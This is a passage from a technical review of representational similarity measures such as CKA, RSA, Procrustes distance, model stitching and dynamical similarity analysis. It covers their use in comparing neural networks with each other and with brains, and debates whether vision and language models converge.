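With good captions, separately trained vision and language models had neighbour scores above 0.3, higher than the score between the two halves of CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. Two models of the same kind scored about 0.5, and by that standard 0.3 is substantial agreement. CLIP's lower score also shows that a model can be good at matching images to text with a modest neighbour score.

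### When should two networks agree?

Both sides of this dispute treat agreement as a product of capability, but the training data also affect it. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained identical networks on separate samples from the same noisy source. In the simplest case, each target is a weighted sum of d input features plus random noise, and the network has one hidden layer and no nonlinear function. Under some simplifying assumptions, which their simulations supported, the correlation between the features that two such networks learn is

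ρ = S / (S + 1/(α − 1)) when α > 1, and ρ = αS / (S + 1/(1 − α)) when α < 1,

where S is the ratio of signal to noise and α is the number of training examples divided by d.

| Training examples per input feature | ρ when S = 1 | ρ when S = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Cleaner data always increase agreement, but more data can reduce it. Agreement collapses near one example per feature, where a network can just barely fit every example exactly, including the noise. The inputs then vary very little in some directions, and fitting the noise along them requires very large weights. These weights differ between the two networks because their noise differs. Umar and Laio report the same pattern in nonlinear networks and on real classification data, with wrong labels acting as noise.

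Agreement can also rise while accuracy falls. When S is 1, going from 0.1 to 0.5 examples per feature raises ρ from 0.05 to 0.17, but it also raises the error on new data by about 50%, according to the standard formula for such linear fits. A rise in agreement among large models could therefore partly reflect larger and cleaner training sets, and doesn't by itself show that the models are better.

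In *Contravariance Theory*, Dan Yamins and Aran Nayebi prove theorems that formalize the idea that hard tasks have few solutions, an idea Huh and colleagues also rely on. They define weak alignment, in which a linear map plus a constant shift turns one network's layer into the other's, and strong alignment, in which individual neurons match one to one, apart from their order and scale.

Their main theorem covers two networks with similar layered architectures that use ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. It assumes weak alignment at two neighbouring layers and applies to neurons that the task uses. A ReLU neuron is used if its total is above zero for some inputs and below zero for others, and if the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. Such a neuron bends the network's response where its total crosses zero, and a linear map can move a bend but can't create or remove one. So if the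 layers before and after the bend both match linearly, each used neuron in one network must have a counterpart in the other.

The hardness of a task is the smallest number m of neurons a network must use to solve it to the required accuracy. In a layer of d neurons, at least a fraction m/d must then match one to one. For example, if a layer has 100 neurons and the task needs 80, at least 80 match. If the network is minimal, meaning the task needs every neuron, they all match. A second group of theorems shows that weak alignment at the last layer alone implies alignment in the earlier layers. Approximate versions cover networks that match imperfectly.

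Even full strong alignment doesn't guarantee a high CKA. With ReLU, matching neurons can differ in scale. If one network multiplies the first neuron of the square X by 10 and another multiplies the second by 10, their neurons match perfectly, but their linear CKA is 0.02. Strong alignment also counts duplicate neurons once, so copying one neuron many times can lower CKA without affecting strong alignment. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that the choice of measure matters little when tasks are hard, but this holds for their two kinds of alignment, not for raw CKA.

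The theorems make convergence more plausible but don't establish it for large models. Language models have far more neurons than any single task needs, but they learn an enormous mix of tasks, and nobody knows how close they are to the minimum size needed for that mix. The theorems also assume similar architectures, so they don't directly cover comparisons between a vision model and a language model.

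### The case for convergence and the case against

The best evidence for convergence is that separately trained vision and language models share more neighbours than expected by chance, in all 204 pairs and after correction for the search over layers. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) adds evidence from interventions. It studies, for each word, the direction in a model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. These directions mostly matched between vision and language models after a single rotation. Adding a word's rotated direction from a text-only model to a vision–language model's activations for one region of an image changed the object that the model reported there. This connects the similarity to behaviour, which a neighbour score can't do, although the vision–language model had itself learned from text.

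The best evidence against convergence is the collapse of the neighbour score in large collections, since models with one shared representation would agree at every scale. The similarity may also have causes other than learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, and attributes much of the similarity to their common architecture. Cui and colleagues found equally high scores between random image networks and traced them to the inputs. A high CKA between language models is therefore weak evidence that they learned the same thing. This objection applies less to the neighbour results for vision and language, because the two models receive different inputs.

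Part of the dispute is about measurement. Whether 10 neighbours among 1,024 images count as "local" is a matter of definition, and the CKA trend disappears after calibration because calibration corrects a known bias. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus among researchers on what the representations converge to.

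Other disagreements are about the models themselves, and a better similarity score won't settle them. One is whether the representations of vision and language models will converge as both improve. Current evidence suggests that the models arrange broad categories similarly but much of the detail differently. But Koepke and colleagues varied only the language models, keeping the vision model fixed, and left the test in which both grow to future work. Another disagreement is whether models have similar representations because they capture the same world or because developers train similar architectures on overlapping internet data. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' shared preferences and hardware may push models towards the same solutions. Separating these explanations would require capable models trained on data that don't overlap, which none of these studies trained.

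## Which measure suits which claim?

Whether vision and language models seem to be converging depends partly on the measure. The same is true of how closely networks resemble the brain, since Soni and colleagues found in 2024 that rankings of networks by this resemblance change with the measure. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) points out that if two measures rank models almost identically, researchers need only one of them, but if the rankings differ, the measures reflect different aspects of the models. According to *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025), there is little consensus on the correct method.

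### When the right answer is known

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, first used linear regression to predict the recorded responses of neurons in the macaque visual cortex from the activations of trained image networks. In areas V2, V4 and IT, the scores of very different architectures had a standard deviation below 0.03. Either the architectures model the cortex equally well, or the method can't distinguish between them.

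To find out, they replaced the brain with a network whose architecture they knew. They took 3,000 units from each layer of this target network and compared them with six candidates, including convolutional networks, a vision transformer and CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections. One candidate always had the target's architecture. There was no measurement noise, so the test was much easier than a comparison with a real brain.

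Regression usually scored the right architecture highest, but a wrong one had the highest median score for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. When the target was ResNet18, CORnet-S sometimes scored highest, which would lead a neuroscientist to infer recurrent connections that ResNet18 doesn't have. Linear CKA gave the right architecture the highest score for every target, although some wrong ones came close. Using all the target's units instead of 3,000 widened the margin.

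Neuroscientists can't count on having the brain's true architecture among their candidate models, and they usually ask a broader question, such as whether the brain uses something like attention. Han and colleagues therefore compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with three target networks, excluding models with the target's own architecture. Scores varied so much within each group that CKA showed no significant difference between the groups for seven layers of ResNet34, seven of a large vision transformer and one of VGG13. Regression showed no significant difference for six, one and three layers of those networks, respectively.

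Photographs and pictures of synthetic objects separated the right architecture from the wrong ones better than images of texture and noise did, even in early layers. But there were only 135 texture and noise images, and at least 3,000 of each other kind. With so few images, the uncorrected CKA formula inflates all scores, which would shrink the differences between architectures whatever the images showed.

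CKA did worse in a different test. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) adjusts data to maximise its similarity to neural recordings, then checks whether the optimised data encodes the task variables as the recordings do. A high score did not guarantee this, and the problem was particularly severe for CKA. The study also found that no fixed threshold marks a good score, because the threshold depends on both the measure and the dataset.

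The two results are compatible. Han and colleagues tested whether the true architecture scores higher than a few others produced by ordinary training, while the optimisation study tested whether anything could score highly without the relevant structure. CKA may therefore be useful for choosing among a few trained candidates and still be weak evidence that the highest-scoring one works like the brain.

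### Twenty-four measures on six tests

*ReSi* compares 24 measures on 14 architectures and seven datasets, covering images, language and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). The models were trained in groups whose similarities could be specified in advance or whose behaviour could be measured. The table gives results for ResNet18 on 100 classes of ImageNet. Jaccard similarity, a neighbour score, is the number of neighbours that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either.

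| What the measure should detect | CKA | RSA | SVCCA | PWCCA | Procrustes | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in accuracy between seeds | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.29 | −0.02 | 0.21 | −0.11 |
| Differences in predicted probabilities between seeds | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| How many training labels were random | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Reliance on an artificial clue to the label | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
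| How much the training images were altered | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Distance between layers of one network | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The first two rows and the last show rank correlations. In the other three rows, a score of 1 means that every pair of models from the same group was more similar than any pair from different groups.

No measure did best throughout. Averaged over all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity did best on images, although few researchers use it, and neighbour scores in general did well on graphs. PWCCA ordered the layers of BERT perfectly but could hardly order those of ResNet18.

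Preprocessing can matter as much as the choice of measure. ReSi includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first scale each layer to the same overall size. For one graph network, the scaled version correlated at 0.63 with differences in predicted probabilities, and the unscaled version at −0.18.

The first two rows of the table are less reliable than the next three. Ten seeds give only 45 pairs of networks, and most correlations below about 0.3 were not significant. CKA's correlation with accuracy differences was 0.36 for ResNet18, 0.03 for VGG11 and −0.20 for VGG19. The tests on groups of models have a different weakness. Their designers acknowledge that they can't fully control what a network learns, and except in the test of layer order, they used only the final hidden layer.

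Researchers now use ReSi to test new measures. Khandaita and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, turn each layer's centered similarity matrix into the probabilities of a random walk between inputs. They scale the matrix down until no entry is below −1/n, then add 1/n to every entry. For the square X, the first row, (2, 0, 0, −2), becomes (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0), so a walk at input 1 stays there half the time and never moves directly to input 4. For the rectangle Y, the first row becomes (0.5, 0.45, 0.05, 0).

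Multiplying the matrices of several layers gives one matrix for a whole network, and CKA can compare two such matrices. This measure tracked accuracy differences between BERT models with a correlation of 0.43, compared with −0.06 for ordinary CKA and 0.35 for the best of the 24 older measures. On the sentence pairs with antonyms, where Ding and colleagues had found no measure above 0.24, its correlation was 0.41.

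However, the new measures use several layers where the older ones use one, and the best choice of layers differed between tests. Layers spread across the network worked best for accuracy, and the deepest layers for predicted probabilities. Someone using these measures on a new problem would have to choose the layers without knowing which would work best. Khandaita and Gerken say that no measure, including theirs, does well on every test.

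### A distance between shapes

Another way to choose a measure is to decide what properties it should have. Williams and colleagues wanted to cluster and map thousands of networks, which requires a true distance. They took one from the statistical study of shape, where two figures have the same shape if one can be moved, rotated and resized to match the other.

The Procrustes distance between two centered layers is the distance that remains after the best rotation or reflection Q:

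d(X,Y) = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖.

There is a closed formula for the minimum. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of XᵀY, then

d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(σ₁ + σ₂ + …).

For the square and the rectangle, ‖X‖² is 8 and ‖Y‖² is 40. XᵀY has 12 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its singular values are 12 and 4. The squared distance is 8 + 40 − 2(12 + 4) = 16, and the distance is 4. We can check this directly because the best rotation here leaves Y unchanged. Each of the four points is then 2 units from its partner, and 4 × 2² = 16.

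Williams and colleagues ignore overall size by using the angle whose cosine is (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) / (‖X‖·‖Y‖). For X and Y this is 16/√320 = 0.89, an angle of 26.6 degrees. CKA sums the squares of the same singular values, so it weights the strongest shared directions more heavily than the Procrustes angle does.

The same construction gives a family of distances, depending on which changes the alignment allows. If it allows only reordering the neurons, the distance measures how well individual neurons match. If each layer is whitened before the rotation, the distance ignores every invertible linear transformation, and its cosine is the average canonical correlation. In between is partial whitening, which multiplies X by

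αI + (1 − α)(XᵀX)^(−1/2)

for some α between 0 and 1, where I is the identity matrix. The example layers show what each choice does:

| Changes the distance ignores, apart from overall size | X and X rotated by 45 degrees | X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering neurons | 45° | 26.6° |
| Rotations and reflections | 0° | 26.6° |
| Rotations and reflections after partial whitening, α = 0.5 | 0° | 21.8° |
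| All invertible linear transformations | 0° | 0° |

These angles all obey the triangle inequality, which many older scores violate in practice. Williams and colleagues compared 48 regions of the mouse brain and found that RSA with Spearman correlation violated it for 14 of the 1,128 pairs of regions. One minus the Procrustes cosine violated it for 17 of those pairs, and for about 10% of the pairs they sampled from a collection of image networks. The angle and the cosine produced somewhat different clusters of brain regions.

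A true distance also makes it easier to treat each network as a point on a map. About 20 dimensions were enough to preserve most distances to within 5% for the brain regions and 10% for the networks. The positions of 2,000 networks on such a map helped predict their accuracy, even when the researchers used only the first layer, which had the same architecture in every network. But Williams and colleagues caution that geometry may be only loosely related to the algorithm a network uses.

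### What a readout could extract

Geometry would matter more for function if similar shapes meant that the same information was available to later layers. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that several scores can be interpreted in this way. Suppose a downstream neuron has to produce a target z, a list with one number per input, from a weighted sum of a layer's activations. It chooses the weights w that maximise

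(1/n) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw.

The first term rewards agreement with the target, and the second is a penalty that depends on the matrix G. The best weights are w = (1/n) G⁻¹Xᵀz. To compare two layers, we can fit a readout from each to the same target, take the dot product of the readouts' outputs, and average it over random targets whose entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

If G is the identity matrix, large weights are penalised, and the normalised average is linear CKA. If G is the layer's own covariance matrix, the penalty depends only on the size of the output, and the normalised average is the mean squared canonical correlation for two layers of equal width. The choice between CKA and CCA therefore depends on whether the readout is limited by the size of its weights or the size of its output.

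In the example, the target (1, 1, −1, −1) separates inputs 1 and 2 from inputs 3 and 4. When large weights are penalized, the readout from X outputs exactly this target, while the readout from Y outputs (9, 9, −9, −9), because Y's first neuron responds more strongly and so gives more output for the same penalty. For the target (1, −1, 1, −1), both readouts output the target itself. The two layers support the same distinctions, but the first is much easier to read from Y, and CKA is 0.78. When only the size of the output is penalized, both readouts reproduce both targets exactly, and the score is 1.

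This gives CKA a clear meaning, but the average covers every possible target, including ones that no later layer would use, such as a random target that assigns unrelated numbers to two nearly identical photographs. Layers X and Z can both produce the target (1, 1, −1, −1), but only X can produce (1, −1, 1, −1). Their CKA would still be 0.50 if Z could produce the second target but not the first, so the score doesn't identify which target Z cannot produce. The formula also works with a chosen set of targets, which is a better test when researchers know which targets later layers use.

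Harvey and colleagues also show that if two layers are close by Procrustes distance, their readouts must be similar on average. The reverse is guaranteed only if the layers have few effective dimensions, so Procrustes distance is the stricter standard. This fits a result in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, which Harvey and colleagues cite, that high Procrustes similarity came with high CKA in practice.

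These results all concern linear readouts, so they show what a later layer could extract in one step, not what it does extract. The paper describes decoding accuracy as an imperfect proxy for function.

### Joining two networks

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another network's representation. Bansal and colleagues (2021) joined the bottom layers of one trained network to the top layers of another and trained only a small layer in between. The drop in accuracy compared with the original networks measures how incompatible the two networks are. Networks with the same architecture could be joined with little loss of accuracy, even when one had learned from labels and the other without them.

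Stitching X to the network above Y is easy, because the new layer only has to triple the first activation. The result of stitching X to the network above Z is harder to predict. No weighted sum of X's neurons correlates with Z's second neuron, so a linear stitching layer can't reproduce it. If the network above Z doesn't use that neuron, accuracy doesn't fall, even though the average canonical correlation is only 0.5. Stitching accuracy therefore depends on what the upper network uses, and it reflects behaviour more directly than a geometric score does.

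The result of stitching also depends on which layer replaces the other. A layer that contains everything in another layer and more can replace it, but the reverse may fail. Linear regression has the same asymmetry, which is why The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* warns against confusing predictive accuracy with similarity. Stitching also requires a working upper network, so it can't replace regression or RSA for brain recordings.

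The main objection is that stitching can succeed too easily, because the new layer is trained on the labels. Smith, Mannering and Marcu argued in 2025 that networks that rely on very different information can still be stitched, and showed that even clusters of random noise could be stitched into trained image networks. Suppose that, near its output, the first network gathers the images of ten classes into ten tight clusters whose centres are linearly independent. A linear map can send those centres to any ten points, including the points where the second network represents the same classes, whether the first network separated the classes by shape or by colour.

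Researchers can test whether two networks rely on different features, such as shape and colour, by showing them images in which those features indicate different classes. The stitched network will follow the feature that its lower half uses, and the network that supplied its upper half will follow the other. It also helps to compare individual answers instead of accuracy, because two networks that are both right 80% of the time can fail on different images. Researchers can also repeat the stitching with an untrained lower network to see how much of the task the new layer can learn by itself.

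### Matching the measure to the claim

*Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) proposes that differences in behaviour should correspond to differences in measured similarity. This requirement is reasonable for claims about behaviour, but would be wrong for a neuroscientist who wants to know whether two brain areas arrange colours alike.

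Claims about individual neurons need a measure that depends on the neuron axes. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues added a clustering objective to networks trained on handwritten digits, which changed how a population of neurons was organised. RSA, CKA and a Procrustes score did not change significantly, although networks trained with and without the objective had different connection patterns.

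The table pairs each kind of claim with measures that could support it and with the check most likely to expose a false positive.

| Claim | Suitable measures | Check it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The two systems have the same geometry | Debiased CKA or Procrustes angle; RSA with a rank correlation if only the order of the distances matters | A shuffled baseline that repeats any search over layers, and a second set of inputs that separates likely confounds |
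| A linear readout could extract the same information from both | Canonical correlation if the readout can amplify weak directions freely, CKA if large weights are costly, or regression in both directions | Many more inputs than neurons, new inputs for testing, and separate results for the targets that matter |
| The two networks behave alike | Agreement between their individual answers; stitching, to test whether one can use the other's layers | Unusual inputs on which different strategies give different answers, and stitching with an untrained network |
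| The two networks have the same neurons | One-to-one matching, or the distance that allows only reordering | The same comparison after randomly rotating one layer, which should make the match clearly worse |

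## Can similarity scores show how a network computes?

A layer's activations are the result of a computation, and two networks can reach the same result in different ways. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out how a trained network produces a particular behaviour by identifying the parts responsible and working out which algorithm they carry out. One motive is safety. If researchers could identify the parts of a language model that produce harmful behaviour, they could look for them before the behaviour appeared.

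*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines two of the field's main terms. A feature is a direction in a layer's activation space (a weighted sum of neurons) that responds to something in the input, such as a curve. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. For example, one circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 detects cars from wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top.

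To show that certain neurons detect curves, Olah and colleagues generated images that made the neurons respond strongly, tested the neurons on synthetic curves and traced the weights leading into them. They then set the weights of a new detector by hand, and it responded much as the originals did. They argue that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. A similarity score gives no such prediction, because it is computed from activations alone.

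### What a rotation can hide

CKA, and RSA with Euclidean distances, ignore rotations. This would cost nothing if networks treated all directions in activation space alike, but ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Suppose the four rows of the square X are the totals that reach two neurons just before ReLU, and a second network has the same totals rotated by 45 degrees:

| Input | Totals | After ReLU | Rotated totals | After ReLU |
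|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
| 2 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, −1.41) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−1.41, 0) | (0, 0) |

The two sets of totals have a CKA of 1. But after ReLU, inputs 2 and 4 are identical in the second network, so no later layer can distinguish them.

Researchers say a layer has a privileged basis when its axes matter in this way. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether trained networks have one. They took a convolutional network that was 92% accurate on CIFAR-10, applied a random rotation to the first layer's totals, froze that layer and retrained the rest. They then did the same to the second layer, and so on. Retraining could not undo the rotations. The error rose about as much as it did when they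 left the same layers untrained, with random weights. Rotating a single layer also raised the error, and by more in deeper layers.

So the choice of axes matters, but the axes can differ between networks. Brown and colleagues matched neurons one to one across seeds, as Li and colleagues had done in 2015, in ResNets up to 32 times the usual width. The quality of the match hardly changed with width, and at every width except the narrowest, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. PWCCA and CKA between seeds do rise with width, so wider networks become more similar in the geometry of their responses but not in what individual neurons do.

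This result also bears on an earlier argument that wide networks are the same apart from the order of their neurons. The evidence was that, after reordering one network's neurons to match another's, one can average their weights with only a small drop in accuracy, and the drop shrinks as the networks get wider. Brown and colleagues found that the drop also shrinks with width when the neurons aren't reordered, and even when one averages a trained network with a random one. Wide networks seem to tolerate averaging better, so the smaller drop is only weak evidence that their neurons match.

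Sharing early layers can make two networks' axes agree more closely. Brown and colleagues froze the first network's two earliest blocks and trained a second network on top of them, and the neurons in the later layers matched much better. This held for a convolutional network and a vision transformer. Many sets of axes seem to work equally well, and the early layers help determine which one a network ends up with.

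### Do different networks learn the same features?

Olah and colleagues also proposed universality, the claim that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. If this is true, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features, but if it is mostly false, they would have to study each important model from scratch.

Olah and colleagues cite the neuron matching of 2015, SVCCA and CKA as earlier work on whether different networks learn the same features, and call this work highly suggestive. But they point out that two features can be highly correlated and still differ in an important way. For example, a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies respond to many of the same photographs. Their own evidence, which they call "anecdotal", is that curve detectors and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse patterns appear in several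 image classifiers.

Individual neurons are often poor units for such a comparison. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations through a hidden layer, usually a much wider one, in which only a few neurons are active for any input. As a result, each hidden neuron tends to respond to a single concept, and researchers treat these neurons as features.

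Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used SVCCA and RSA to compare such features across language models. They changed what the rows of the table stand for. Each row is now a feature, described by the weights with which the autoencoder writes it back into the model's activations. Features in two models have no natural pairing, so they first paired each feature with the one in the other model whose activations correlated with it most strongly on the same text. The scores then test whether the paired features are arranged alike. Some of the SVCCA results were:

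| Models and layers | Features compared | SVCCA | Same features, paired at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 11, and Gemma-2 9B, layer 21 | all retained pairs | 0.70 | 0.009 |
| Pythia-70m, layer 3, and Pythia-160m, layer 5 | 24 about emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Pythia-70m, layer 3, and Pythia-160m, layer 5 | 126 about the calendar | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-1 2B, layer 12, and Gemma-2 2B, layer 14 | 35 about emotions | 0.60 | 0.12 |
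| Gemma-1 2B, layer 12, and Gemma-2 2B, layer 14 | 21 about countries | 0.39 | 0.17 (not significantly lower) |

For the first pair of models, the RSA score was only 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs. SVCCA ignores most linear stretching and RSA doesn't, so a linear map seems to turn much of one model's arrangement of features into the other's, while the distances between features agree only weakly.

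Lan and colleagues typically kept about 20% of the feature pairs. They dropped features that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose most activating tokens had no keyword in common, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. Choosing pairs by their activations doesn't guarantee that their weights are arranged alike, so the high scores are evidence about the features that remain, but not about the other 80%. The models in each comparison also shared a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and most pairs of models came from the same family.

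The pairing step could match a fur detector with a dog detector, which is the weakness that Olah and colleagues described. Lan and colleagues also cite studies in which different autoencoders learned a notable share of features that the others lacked, so a feature without a partner may reflect the autoencoder and not the language model. Later methods avoid pairing by learning one set of features for several models together. *SharedSAE* (2026), for example, proposes a single feature dictionary across language models. A shared dictionary still doesn't show that two models use a feature for the same purpose.

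### The same geometry from differently organised neurons

Two layers can represent inputs with exactly the same similarities even when their neurons respond differently. For example, one layer could contain two copies of each neuron of the square X, and another could contain X's two neurons once each, plus their sum and their difference, both divided by √2. Both layers have the similarity matrix 2XXᵀ, so their CKA is 1. But the first layer has two pairs of identical neurons, while the second has four neurons with different response patterns.

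The experiment by Bertram and colleagues produces this kind of difference by training. Their added objective pushed neurons to specialise in single digits. To compare the arrangements of neurons, they used a Gromov–Wasserstein score, which looks for the matching between two sets of points that best preserves the distances within each set. They trained 20 ordinary and 20 clustered networks and compared both groups with ordinary networks:

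| Score | Ordinary networks | Clustered networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of neuron arrangement | 0.958 | 0.502 |

In a separate series of runs with an objective five times as strong, the similarity of neuron arrangement fell to 0.28, while CKA fell only slightly, to 0.94.

There is good evidence that the clustered networks work differently inside, but only weak evidence that they behave differently. In the second convolutional layer, for example, neurons that prefer the same digit were more strongly connected to one another. On heavily blurred digits, the clustered networks averaged 28.2% accuracy against 31.8% for the other networks. That difference was barely significant overall and wasn't significant at any single level of blur. The researchers acknowledge that their objective changed both the sharpness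 of the neurons' responses and their connections, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

They found a similar gap in recordings from mice. Samples of 5% of the neurons in the retina or visual cortex could nearly reproduce the full population's RSA and CKA results. Some of these samples came from one small region of the neuron arrangement, and in the retina, such samples leave out most of the known cell types.

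Scores can also differ between networks that use the same mechanism. This happens with the networks of Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, which differ only in the offset of their neurons' preferred angles. These networks perform equally well on tasks that treat all angles alike, even when their neurons are noisy, as long as the noise depends on the stimulus only through a neuron's noiseless response.

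### Prominent features and features in use

Similarity scores also give most weight to whatever varies most in a layer, which may not be everything the network uses. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small network trained to report two independent properties of its input. One was easy to compute, needing only a weighted sum of the inputs, and the other was highly nonlinear. The network learned both perfectly, and both had the same role in the last hidden layer, where a linear classifier read them out. But the easy property accounted for more than 50% of that layer's variance and the hard one for about 5%.

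With that ratio of ten to one, and one direction for each property, the layer's CKA with a layer that represents only the easy property is 10/√101, or 0.995. Its CKA with a layer that represents only the hard property is 1/√101, or 0.10. Lampinen and colleagues found this pattern with RSA, where networks trained on both tasks looked very similar to networks trained on the easy task and very different from networks trained on the hard one. Networks trained on several hard tasks even resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easier tasks, although the latter networks could not solve the hard tasks.

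One cause is that networks learn easy properties first, and training on the hard property beforehand narrowed the gap. The other is that a nonlinear property can be computed in several ways. To detect when exactly one of two inputs is on, for example, a network can draw its boundaries in different places, and each choice discards different information. As a result, no transformation can fully turn one network's representation into another's, even though both give the right answer.

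Neuroscientists estimate the noise ceiling from the agreement between subjects. If two brains compute something in incompatible ways, that part of their activity lowers the ceiling as though it were noise, so a model could reach the ceiling and still lack the computation.

Lampinen and colleagues doubt that a better score would solve the problem. Cosine similarity, which depends less obviously on variance, gave similar biases. Ignoring variance altogether would give noise as much weight as signal, and in their small network all but two of the layer's dimensions are irrelevant to the output. Experiments that alter activations provide stronger evidence, but researchers usually alter the features they have already found, often with methods that favour high-variance features. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting with a full description of what the system does, then looking for the part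 of the representation responsible for each behaviour.

Homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted numbers, is an extreme example of the gap between representation and computation. Each step of the calculation is correct, but no simple readout of the intermediate values reveals what they stand for. The technique is too slow for many practical uses, which may hint at why brains and networks tend to use more readable codes.

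### Comparing how activity evolves

In recurrent networks, the computation lies in how activity changes from one moment to the next, so one could compare the changes and leave the shape of the states aside. Mitchell Ostrow, Adam Eisen, Leo Kozachkov and Ila Fiete introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) for this purpose in 2023. As *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) describes it, the method first fits a matrix A to each network that maps its activity at one time step to its activity at the next. The distance between two networks is then

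d = min over C of ‖A_X − C A_Y C⁻¹‖,

where C is any rotation or reflection. Rotating a network's activity by C turns its matrix A into CAC⁻¹, so the minimum removes differences that are due only to the choice of axes.

Suppose that four inputs place each of two recurrent networks at the corners of the square X. At every step, the first network turns each state by 90 degrees around the centre, and the second turns it by 180. At any given moment, the four states of each network form the same square up to a rotation, so a CKA computed step by step is always 1. The fitted matrices are

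A_X = (0, −1; 1, 0) and A_Y = (−1, 0; 0, −1),

with a semicolon between rows. No rotation changes A_Y, and the four entries of A_X − A_Y are all 1 or −1, so the distance is 2.

DSA still requires choosing which changes to ignore. If we triple the first neuron's activity in the first network and adjust its weights to compensate, the network computes the same thing, but its matrix becomes (0, −3; 1/3, 0). Its distance from the original is 2.1, more than the distance between the two networks with different dynamics. The fitted matrix is also linear, so it only approximates the dynamics of a nonlinear network.

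*Phase codes* used DSA to map the solutions that recurrent networks found for an arithmetic task, and *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) applied it to dynamics that emerge in recurrent networks. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) and *Beyond DSA* (2026) develop the approach further. *Beyond DSA* bases its comparison on conjugacy. Two systems are conjugate when an invertible change of coordinates turns the trajectories of one into those of the other. Bertram and colleagues included DSA among their measures for the recordings and found that it also missed differences in how the neurons were organised.

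### Testing for the same algorithm

None of the scores above has a natural threshold for deciding that two networks use the same mechanism. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose one in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. Many different networks can carry out the same algorithm, so Sun and Toneva ask whether two models differ more from each other than variants of a single model do.

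They make the variants by altering components that play no part in the behaviour, which should leave the algorithm intact. Each round consists of two tests, one for each model. The first test is whether model 1's representations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of model 2, and the second reverses the roles. Closeness here means how well a linear map can turn one representation into the other. If s is the number of positive answers over n rounds, the score, called congruity, is

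1 − |s/n − 1|.

When the two models can't be told apart, each test comes out positive about half the time, so s/n and congruity are both about 1. When each model is always closer to its own variant, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They hand-wrote six Transformers to solve it, four that sort the list and two that count, and generated 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between variants of the same solution. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions, so it also reflected broader similarities between algorithms.

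They then tested language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier circuit studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models use another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. However, two Pythia models had unexpectedly high congruity with GPT-2 models, which the researchers could not fully explain.

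This is the best evidence so far that representations can help identify an algorithm. But to make the variants for the language models, Sun and Toneva had to know which components belonged to the circuit, so the method saves only part of the work of interpretation. Their theorems also show that it should fail when one algorithm has many very different implementations, because similar representations then place only a loose limit on how much two algorithms can differ.

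### Where to look first

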